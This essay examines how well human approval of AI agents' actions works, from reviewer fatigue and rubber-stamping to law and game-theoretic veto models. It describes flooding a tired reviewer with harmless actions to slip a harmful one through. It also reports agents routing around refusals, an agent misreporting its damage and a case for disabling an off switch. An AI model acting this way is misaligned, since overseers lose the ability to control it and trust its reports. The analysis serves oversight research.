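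Some misses happen because people who repeatedly press the same key start to press it out of habit. In one experiment, people no longer missed rare targets more often once they could correct their last answer. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* adds that later studies found only a marginal benefit from allowing corrections when the search was difficult. An undo button would help the owner if she realised just after clicking that she had allowed a deletion by mistake, but not if she had approved a bad merge because it looked fine.

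### Attention that runs out

A reviewer can also have too much to review. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce plans, actions and results faster than people can properly check them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when this wears a reviewer down. The study is a simulation, and no human reviewers took part. A guard program scores each action that a coding agent proposes. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a simulated person, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has already handled:

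reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is her capacity, the number of requests she can review while still catching every problem. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. Suppose the owner who moved her customer records by answering sixty prompts had a capacity of 25. At command 41, which merged the records that shared an email address, she would have about a 68% chance of catching a problem. At command 58, which deleted the old table, her chance would be about 34%.

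Turan ran the model on 125 actions, about two-thirds of which he had labelled as needing approval or deserving a block. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends too few to the person, but if it sends too many, the person tires and approves the dangerous ones. The best setting was therefore below the maximum at every capacity he tried.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if she sees everything |
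|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by burying a harmful action among harmless ones. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, Turan compared a cautious guard that sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions with a more selective one that sends 26%. Adding 50 harmless actions was enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success with the cautious guard, but with the selective guard it began to succeed only when the attacker had added about 100.

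Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from assuming that people tire in this way, so the model can't show that real reviewers do. The model also assumes that nobody takes a break and that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. It is still useful to treat each unnecessary prompt as using up attention that a later one may need. That supports asking about fewer actions, as well as Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that organisations rotate reviewers. However, even a rested reviewer would have good reason to demand strong evidence of a rare danger.

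### Prompts that don't show what will happen

Even a rested, attentive person can't judge an action from a prompt that leaves out its effect. In signal-detection terms, an uninformative prompt lowers d′. If d′ fell from 2 to 1 in the example where 1% of requests are dangerous, the best possible reviewer would catch about 4% of the dangerous requests instead of 44%, and would do almost as well without reading the prompts.

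Felt and colleagues found that Android's permission screens had this problem. In their online survey, 302 of 308 users answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only eight got all three right. The screens named the parts of the phone that an app could use, such as "full Internet access", but people had to work out the danger themselves. Large headings misled them further. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as chose the right answer.

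Misunderstandings like this can reduce attention as well as accuracy. Someone who overestimates what each permission allows will think nearly every app asks for something dangerous, so she has little reason to read any one request closely. Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe what could go wrong and that Android stop showing warnings that carry no clear risk. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with agents is consistent with this advice, since people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the display stated an action's combined effect.

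A clearer prompt may be the most promising remedy because it gives people a better basis for deciding when to raise an alarm, which can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. Rewards and short periods when targets are frequent mostly change how readily people raise one.

### Would directing avoid these problems?

An owner who directs an agent avoids much of the habituation because she writes her instructions once instead of answering the same approval prompt sixty times. But if she has the agent move records every month, she may start pasting in last month's instructions without rereading them, and she may skim the agent's completion reports because she has seen so many like them.

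The rarity of problems affects her less while the agent is working. Once she has blocked deletion, the block applies to the thousandth attempt as it did to the first, and nobody has to stay alert. But she faces the same trade-off when she decides whether to keep the block, because after a year without an accident, a rule that slows down every job can seem not worth keeping. When she checks finished work, she is looking, like the radiologists, for an occasional error among results that are nearly always fine.

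Directing requires a person's attention less often than approving does, but most of that attention is needed at the start. Someone who directs five agents at once could still run out of attention, as an approver does.

Missing information is the problem that still affects an owner most when she sets an agent's limits, because she needs to know what the agent could do before she can limit it. Felt and colleagues asked 25 people whether an app on their own phone could send text messages. They could look at its list of permissions, but only nine answered correctly. Several assumed that permission to use the internet or read the phone's status would be enough, and even a man with some experience of programming for Android got it wrong. To answer with confidence, they needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts. An owner choosing the access rights for an agent's login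 faces the same difficulty. She can take her time and look things up, which someone answering a prompt may feel she can't, but any mistake will apply to every job the agent does with that login.

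## When does a signature count as human involvement?

A shop owner who approves a bad merge mostly harms her own business. In a welfare office, an insurance company or a court, the person who signs a decision usually loses nothing if it is wrong, while somebody else loses a benefit, a payment or the privacy of their home. Lawmakers often require a human signature on such decisions because so much depends on them. But many signers rubber-stamp these decisions, approving them without examining them. Habit and tiredness explain some of this, but organisations also cause it through how they measure work, share information and assign blame.

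### Signing in seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. Mismatches went to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files; one former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds.

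One of the doctors denied 121,000 claims in two months, which takes about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken her more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. She could not have reviewed them all, however conscientious she was. To have every claim reviewed, Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors, which the former executive who led the system's design called inefficient. Instead, it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

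Cigna called the reporting biased and said it was incorrect that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. Cigna says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that a physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. These points give reason to think that a careless signature does limited harm, but they don't show that the doctor who signed had reviewed anything.

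Polish job centres had a less extreme version of the same problem. From 2014 to 2019, they used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to training and other help. A case-worker filled in most of a 24-question form, and the program scored the answers with a formula that the labour ministry kept secret. People in the third group could not join the regular employment programmes. Case-workers made the final decision, but they changed fewer than 4% of the program's recommendations.

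That figure somewhat understates their influence, because some case-workers chose their answers on the form to produce the group they thought was right. They were exercising judgement, but the records would show them agreeing with the program.

Even judges, for whom reviewing other people's requests is a central part of the job, can approve them quickly. Police in the United States generally need a judge's warrant to search a home, and the judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence there. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically over three years. Judges eventually approved 98% of them. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one application in ten within 60 seconds.

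Judges took only about a minute longer to approve an application for every 600 extra words, a pace more than twice as fast as most adults read. Police reuse a lot of text, so a judge can sensibly skip some of it. But de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of the approved warrants and found cases where review had clearly failed. They recall a warrant from Louisville, Kentucky, that led to the police killing of Breonna Taylor in her home in 2020. According to press reports, the judge who approved it signed five warrants of that type in twelve minutes.

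### What it costs to refuse

In all three systems, refusing took more work than approving. Polish case-workers had to write a justification only if they disagreed with the program, and according to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. A Cigna doctor who opened a file would have fallen behind on the scorecard. Utah's judges spent longer on the applications they denied, and the police could then resubmit a denied application, as they did with one that they submitted seventeen times in all.

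The judges also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because judges seldom find out whether a search turned up what the police expected. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but de Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 cases in three other states in which defendants tried this for physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.7%. A judge may sign too readily for years without hearing about it, but if she often refuses, she will hear from officers she has to deal with again.

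Blame can also give a case-worker a reason to follow a program she doubts. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to the program, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers. Some people also defer because they trust the machine too much. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate.

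American judges, on the other hand, often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing before trial. A plausible reason is that the public blames a judge for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, but rarely notices when a judge detains someone who would have been harmless. If so, reviewers lean towards whichever answer is safer for themselves rather than simply deferring to machines, though in most offices the machine's answer is the safer one.

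These pressures suggest that training people to pay attention would not be enough. Earlier research focused on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on machines. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish program, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shaped how staff supervised the program.

### Decisions made before anyone signs

The people who signed had little or no say over the choices that mattered most. A case-worker could move an individual to another group, but she could not change the scoring formula. Polish officials had adjusted the formula until it put about 60% of unemployed people in the middle group and 20% in each of the other two, without basing these proportions on any analysis of what people needed. In 2015, they changed the target to 70% in the middle group and 15% in each of the others, which they expected to affect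 hundreds of thousands of people.

Cigna's list worked similarly. In 2014, the company was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They added it, and those denials then went to Cigna's doctors to sign. If we judge by who wrote the options, the officials directed the system and the doctors only approved its output.

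A careful reviewer at the end of such a process can still correct individual errors. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, appealed when it refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no documented history of the deficiency the test was meant to detect. Then a reviewer from an outside company read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so even a perfect appeal system would leave most mistaken denials in place.

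### Can requiring oversight do harm?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches. One is to restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around this with a token signature. Another is to tell officials to use their discretion and override the algorithm where appropriate. But in most of the research Green reviews, people are bad at judging when to override, and they reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

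The remaining policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands it and considers other information. Green doubts that these conditions help much. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence (automation bias), even after training and explicit instructions to check.

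Green also argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, might be biased and violate defendants' right to due process. It still let judges consult the scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that the court's worries still apply if it can.

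Green therefore wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This would shift human control from approving individual outputs to directing, since people would decide in advance whether to use the system and for what. This approach would have suited the Polish case, where the most important choice was a formula that neither the public nor parliament had seen.

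The argument has two weak points. First, Green acknowledges that the evidence on overriding is mixed, since staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Second, he shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend controversial algorithms, but he doesn't show how many of those algorithms they would have abandoned without it. Some agencies might have used the same systems with no reviewer. Removing Cigna's doctors would have done patients little harm because the doctors added almost nothing, but removing a reviewer who reads the files would do much more.

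### Who takes the blame?

A signature can make a person responsible even when it gives her little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly a plane whose behaviour they didn't understand. Many accounts blamed the crash on pilot error.

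According to Green, oversight rules put frontline staff in the same position. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the agency called it a "second opinion" that a person would review. Managers can then credit the algorithm when things go well and hold the caseworker responsible when they don't.

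A reviewer with limited control can still be to blame. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows that she hasn't read them, and she could refuse to sign. A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask whether a competent person could have caught the error with the time and information the reviewer had. If not, most of the blame belongs to whoever set those conditions, though the reviewer may still be responsible for pretending to have checked.

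The same question applies to someone who has just approved an agent's sixtieth command, a deletion. The log will record that a person authorised it, even if the prompt never showed what the command would delete. A permission prompt can therefore protect the company that makes the agent while doing little to protect the user.

### Can a reviewer matter while refusing almost nothing?

Defenders of review have a good explanation for these high approval rates. If police officers expect a judge to read their applications closely, they won't file weak ones, so the judge will refuse very few.

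Suppose officers want to carry out 1,000 searches, of which 100 lack good grounds. One judge is known to be careful, so officers drop 90 of the weak applications. She refuses five of the other ten and approves 99.5% of the applications she sees. A second judge deters nobody, refuses five of the 100 weak applications and also approves 99.5%. The careful judge has prevented 95 bad searches and the second judge only five, although their approval rates are the same.

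Some of the evidence from Utah supports this reply. Judges denied about 6% of applications at the first attempt, so they were reading at least some of them. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Several police officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift, so strict judges evidently deterred officers. But if an officer only has to wait a few hours for a lenient judge, the strict judge delays the search without preventing it.

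Applicants may also hold back because applying takes effort. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the old process, in which officers had to find a judge and answer questions, discouraged them from seeking warrants on thin evidence, and that electronic systems have removed this obstacle. Judges weren't necessarily more thorough then. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found that the median length was two minutes and twelve seconds. If the older system did produce better searches, the effort of applying may have contributed more than the judge's reading.

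Neither kind of deterrence worked on Cigna's software, because a doctor's refusal had no consequences for it and generating another denial took no effort. Scrutiny could have deterred only the officials who wrote the list, and they knew the doctors would sign. AI agents also make requests with almost no effort, and an agent that is refused may look for another route, as a Codex user told Salerno and colleagues. A person who approves nearly everything an agent proposes therefore can't assume that her presence deters bad proposals.

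### What the law requires of a reviewer

Suppose the owner of our small firm uses an agent to screen 300 job applications. The agent proposes rejecting 280 of them, and she clicks to confirm. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Losing the chance of a job can be significant enough, so Article 22 may apply unless the owner's clicks count as human involvement.

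Regulators don't accept a token review. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, they require that the reviewer be allowed to reverse the decision and know enough to judge the case on all the relevant information. The owner can reverse a rejection, but if she saw only a list of names, she didn't have that information. Article 22 thus requires the reviewer to have a real power to refuse, but not to have set the task.

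Setting the task is not enough to count as human involvement. If the owner wrote every hiring criterion herself and let the agent reject applicants automatically, each rejection would still be solely automated. The regulators' guidance treats a speeding fine the same way if it rests purely on a camera's evidence, even though people chose the speed limit. For this purpose, the law gives more weight to careful approval than to careful direction. This makes sense because a person who looks at the individual case may notice what the rules missed, as with the duplicate records in the database move.

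In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

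This test depends on what people do with a score, so a power to refuse that nobody uses may not count. But the court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous here as it is for permission prompts. Some guidance in Green's survey treats too much agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which could push reviewers to disagree for appearances' sake. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, acknowledges that organisations have few rulings to help them.

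The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer needs. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under another article, employers must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and most other high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

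Article 14 lets the overseer refuse and interrupt, but not set the task. The developer specifies the system's intended purpose, the employer decides to use the system, and the overseer may be a junior employee who took part in neither choice. Where the Act is strictest, it adds more approval by generally requiring two qualified people to each confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, before anyone acts on it.

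Someone can have these powers without being able to use them well. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continually assess whether human control works, since failed oversight may even leave the people affected worse off. The firm's owner could easily test herself by having a colleague slip a few obviously strong candidates into the list of proposed rejections and seeing whether she overturns those rejections.

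Singapore has gone further towards directing. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidance on agents in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records a revision on 20 May. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". According to FutureCIO, the framework recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and choosing significant checkpoints that require a person's approval. The owner might let her agent sort applications but not send rejections, and check the borderline cases herself.

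Of these four, only Singapore's guidance covers both the power to set limits and the power to refuse. It doesn't require the same person to hold both, so a manager could set generous limits and leave the approving to a clerk. But it does offer some protection against the crumple zone. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, organisations should allocate responsibility clearly and audit whether their human approvals are effective. An insurer that audited its doctors this way would soon find that 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to review a claim.

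## What can a person secure who may only say yes or no?

Cigna's doctors would have caught more mistaken denials if they had opened each patient's file and had five minutes to read it, but they still couldn't have changed the list that produced those denials. Anyone who may only accept or refuse depends on what the other side proposes. Three formal models, from the study of referendums, the economics of the firm and AI research, can be used to work out how much a person can get from that position. They show what someone loses by being limited to yes or no, even when they choose sensibly, but not how people actually behave.

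### One offer, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) offers an explanation of how public agencies win larger budgets than most voters want. In several American states, voters decide school budgets by referendum. Officials propose a figure, and if the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, which may be zero. Whoever writes the proposal is the agenda setter. Because the setter makes the only offer, voters must choose between that offer and the fallback, even if they would prefer a different figure.

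The owner of our small firm is in the same position if her agent proposes a way to clean up duplicate customer records and she may only accept or refuse. The possible clean-ups can be placed on a line, with her loss equal to the distance from her preferred outcome, a moderate clean-up at 0. If she refuses, the records stay as they are, at -6. The agent leans towards 10, where it merges all records that look alike. It needn't want this as a person would, since a bias left over from training has the same effect.

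She will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is as far from 0 as -6 is. An agent with this information proposes 6, and she says yes. Although she has used her veto correctly, she is no better off than if she had refused.

An agent that leans only towards 2 will propose 2. She accepts that too, and her loss falls from 6 to 2 without her writing any instructions. The table adds two cases with a different fallback.

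| If she refuses, she is at | The agent leans towards | It proposes | Her loss if she accepts | Her loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| -6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| -1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| -12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that Oregon school districts with a low fallback budget, which the state calculated from a figure for 1916, would end up spending more than districts with a high one. They also found that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because a school with a basic budget can stay open after a no vote, so officials can't threaten voters with closing it. An owner who lets her agent export the records and build a trial copy without permission gets a similar benefit, because refusing the next step no longer leaves her with nothing.

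If she directs the agent instead, its bias doesn't matter as long as it follows her instructions. Her loss is then the error in those instructions, since she may misjudge what the records need. Directing is better when that expected error is smaller than the loss the agent's bias can cause her. If her instructions miss by 4 on average, she should direct the agent that leans towards 10 and approve the proposals of the one that leans towards 2.

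The average miss can mislead if large errors are disproportionately harmful. Suppose her loss grows with the square of the distance. Instructions that are exactly right six times in ten and miss by 10 the rest of the time still miss by 4 on average, but their average loss is 40. Accepting the proposal at 6 gives her a loss of 36, so approving is now slightly better. How far people's instructions miss in practice has to be measured.

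Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, no uncertainty, a setter who knows what voters will accept, and a fallback outside the setter's control. These assumptions fit agents only loosely. The owner benefits because she can refuse and ask again and because the agent seldom knows exactly where her limit lies. The fallback is more worrying because the agent's work changes it. If the firm's customers are split between two databases by command 41, stopping may leave her worse off than if she had never started. That would make her more likely to say yes, even if the agent isn't scheming.

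### Formal and real authority

The owner in that model knows exactly what each proposal would do to her records. In practice she would have to find out, which takes effort. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask how much effort a sensible superior would make. They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

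In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one project is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her best project, worth B to her. If she isn't but he is, she signs whatever he proposes. His choice is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is

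EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of becoming informed

When an approver signs off on a proposal without being informed about it, she keeps formal authority, but the person who proposed it has real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off.

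Suppose that becoming informed costs BE²/2, so that certainty costs far more than a quick look and the cost rises with the stakes. Raising E slightly gains her (1 − αe)B per unit, the difference between her best project and what she can expect from signing. It costs her BE per unit. She stops where the two are equal:

E = 1 − αe

If α and e are both 0.9, she informs herself 19% of the time. If the agent improves until αe is 0.97, she does so 3% of the time. After subtracting her effort, being able to check adds 1.8% of B in the first case and less than 0.05% in the second. Her total payoff rises from about 0.83B to 0.97B with the better agent, but in this model she maximizes it by signing nearly everything unread.

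The exact percentages depend on how much effort we assume checking takes. If it takes the same effort whatever the stakes, a decision that matters ten times as much should get ten times the scrutiny, so 3% becomes 30%. Developers describe roughly this when they say they look harder at requests to delete things.

Aghion and Tirole also note that if the principal starts looking only after a proposal arrives, her effort no longer depends on how often the subordinate has something to propose. The formula becomes E = 1 − α, so when α is 0.9, her effort is 10% instead of 19%. Permission prompts work this way because nobody can read one before it appears. Her scrutiny therefore falls only as the agent's choices get better.

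A principal with several subordinates divides her attention among them. If the burden of checking depends on her total effort and she oversees five agents like the first one, she informs herself about each only 3.8% of the time. Urgency also reduces checking, because she loses money while she investigates. If a product's life is short enough, the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model approves it without checking.

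Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving a subordinate the final say is that a person who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. This is a weak reason to let a software agent decide, because rejecting its plans doesn't discourage it.

However, the person working beside the AI may well make less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model so that an AI finds the organisation's best project with probability E, without effort, while a human employee decides how hard to look. When the AI makes the final decision, the employee's effort in the paper's simplest example is 1 − E. Suppose the best project is worth 1 to the organisation and the projects the employee finds are worth 0.9. Without the AI, he makes full effort and the organisation gets 0.9. With an AI that succeeds half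 the time, he makes half the effort, and the organisation gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time for the organisation to do as well as it did without the AI.

That comparison leaves out the effort the employee saves, which he presumably values. Still, it explains why Athey and colleagues think an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI, or leave the final decision to the human. People in their model try harder when they make the final decision, though even then they try less as the AI improves.

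The model also fits agents poorly when a proposal could do harm. In the basic model, signing without reading is never harmful, because the subordinate's favourite project always has some value to the principal, but an agent may propose a deletion. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that if one of the plausible projects would hurt the principal, she can withhold her signature until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules it out. She must be able to verify that evidence, so an owner could refuse a deletion until she has seen a backup restored. The agent's word that a backup exists wouldn't be enough, given that the Replit agent wrongly reported that its damage was permanent.

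They instead use the contract to rule out a project that both sides know in advance to be harmful, and reserve a veto for harms that come to light only later. By that reasoning, the owner should forbid the deletion before the job begins, and her right to refuse is more useful for the merge, which she didn't foresee.

### When is it worth asking?

Every request for approval also takes time and attention, so it matters how much the answer improves the result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this from the machine's side. A robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's answer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. The human allows the action if it is good for her and otherwise switches the robot off.

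"The Off-Switch Game" proves that waiting for a rational human's yes or no is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad for her, because the robot learns something from her answer. If she says yes, the action must be good, and if she says no, the robot is better off not having acted.

Suppose an agent's action is worth +1 with probability 0.97 and −20 with probability 0.03. Acting without review has an expected value of 0.97 − 0.60, or 0.37. A perfect reviewer would block every bad action and raise the expected value to 0.97, a gain of 0.60. A reviewer who passes every good action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, the share that Anthropic's testers caught, would add 0.03 × 0.136 × 20, or about 0.08.

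| What the agent does | Expected value | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.37 | 0 |
| Asks a perfect reviewer | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Asks a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of bad actions and no good ones | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Asks a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of everything | 0.32 | -0.05 |

If the burden on the owner of answering the prompt exceeds about a twelfth of the value of a good action, asking the third reviewer wastes her time. The fourth reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because she refuses good actions as readily as bad ones. Anthropic didn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell which of these two reviewers they resemble more.

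Whether an agent should ask for approval of a riskier action depends heavily on who reviews it. If the chance of harm is 10%, acting without asking is worth -1.1 on average. Asking the third reviewer raises this only to about -0.83, so the agent should drop the action. With a perfect reviewer, asking would be worth 0.90.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, noting that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. But the error they analyse is mild. Their fallible human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more error. She is most likely to err when little is at stake, and she approves a harmful action at most half the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so no value of β describes them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends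 the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold.

The original result also assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the second assumption and find that always asking may no longer be best, even with a perfectly rational human. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, while the user knows only which version she has. The pair do better if the assistant runs the code that can't do much damage and asks only about the code that might crash her computer, which also lets her infer something about the code from whether the assistant asks.

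*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a chief executive with no technical background who oversees a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login software, which is worth +430 if the existing code is sound and -840 if it contains a hidden flaw. The executive has only her own estimate to go on, a 30% chance of a flaw. On average, the proposal is therefore worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, so she would approve it. The agent has read the code and found the flaw, but it goes ahead without asking because asking reduces the payoff and she would say yes anyway.

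The harm happens even though nobody is careless or ill-intentioned and the executive makes the best decision she can with what she knows. If the agent asks for approval only when it has found a problem, and she knows this, she refuses and the result is 0 instead of -840. If the agent instead sends sixty similar prompts, one for every command, she can't tell from a request whether that particular command has a problem.

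All of this relies on an agent that shares the human's aims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the agent must be suitably uncertain about its objective and treat human interventions as evidence about it. An agent that is certain of its goal lacks this reason to welcome a refusal. One Codex user's agent stopped asking for permission and continued by another route. It may have been following its instructions as it understood them, but it behaved as though each refusal were an obstacle.

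Even a well-meaning agent can have a reason to bypass its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the agent could learn what the overseer wants in some other way, it might do best to disable its off switch, find out, and then decide. They also warn against making an agent doubt itself more than the evidence warrants, because it would be less useful even though it would defer more readily.

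### Amending, choosing and replacing

A real owner can usually do more than answer yes or no. In the first model, if she can amend the agent's proposal, she moves it from 6 to 0, and the agent's lean no longer leaves her worse off. She is now directing, by the test of who writes the options, and takes on the risk of error that comes with it. If her amendments miss by 4 on average, she does better to amend the proposal at 6 and leave the one at 2 unchanged.

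The agent also learns more from an amendment than from a refusal. If she refuses command 58, which deletes the old customer table, the agent can't tell whether she objects to deleting that table, to deleting it today, or to deleting anything. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission tools let users distinguish denying a single action from ruling out a whole approach.

Freedom to amend can backfire, though, when the agent knows more than the owner does. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2004) studies a principal who can decide beforehand what happens if she refuses. Suppose a job needs between 0 and 100 gigabytes of storage. Only the agent knows the exact amount, and it always wants 10 more than that. The owner announces that if she refuses a request, the agent will get 90. When the job needs 50, the agent asks for 60, and she approves because 90 would be worse. When the job needs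 85, the agent asks for 90. The outcome is the same as if she had let it choose any amount up to 90 from the start.

Mylovanov proves that, in this kind of setting, a principal who picks the default well can use a veto to get any result she could get by another method. The veto works because she has set a limit in advance, which is directing. If she could also substitute her own figure after each request, she would be tempted to cut every request by 10. An agent that expected this would pad its requests, and both would be worse off on average. Today's agents may not bargain like this within a single job, but an agent that learned from which requests users approve could gradually start doing so.

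Economists disagree about whether a veto is worth keeping. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping one usually makes the principal worse off, unless her interests and the agent's conflict severely. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that keeping a veto makes her better off when it deters the agent from low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. But an AI agent loses almost nothing when it is refused, so a veto is unlikely to deter it.

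Romer and Rosenthal's voters can't keep rejecting budgets until they see one they like. An agent can produce another plan in seconds, so the owner can easily send a plan back several times. Claude Code users, who reject 39% of plans, seem to do something like this. The owner's position is weaker if she has a deadline or doesn't know what a better plan would look like.

She could also ask for several options at once. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer who isn't sure what the other side will refuse may do best to offer a menu. Under some conditions, the best menu contains everything between the fallback and the proposer's own favourite. In the clean-up example, that menu runs from -6 to 10, and she picks 0.

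The approver gets this good result because the proposer thinks she might refuse. Kartik and colleagues find that the menu shrinks when the proposer expects her to agree, and an agent whose users approve 97% of its requests has little reason to expect a refusal. Such an agent may offer her three options that all lie between 5 and 6.

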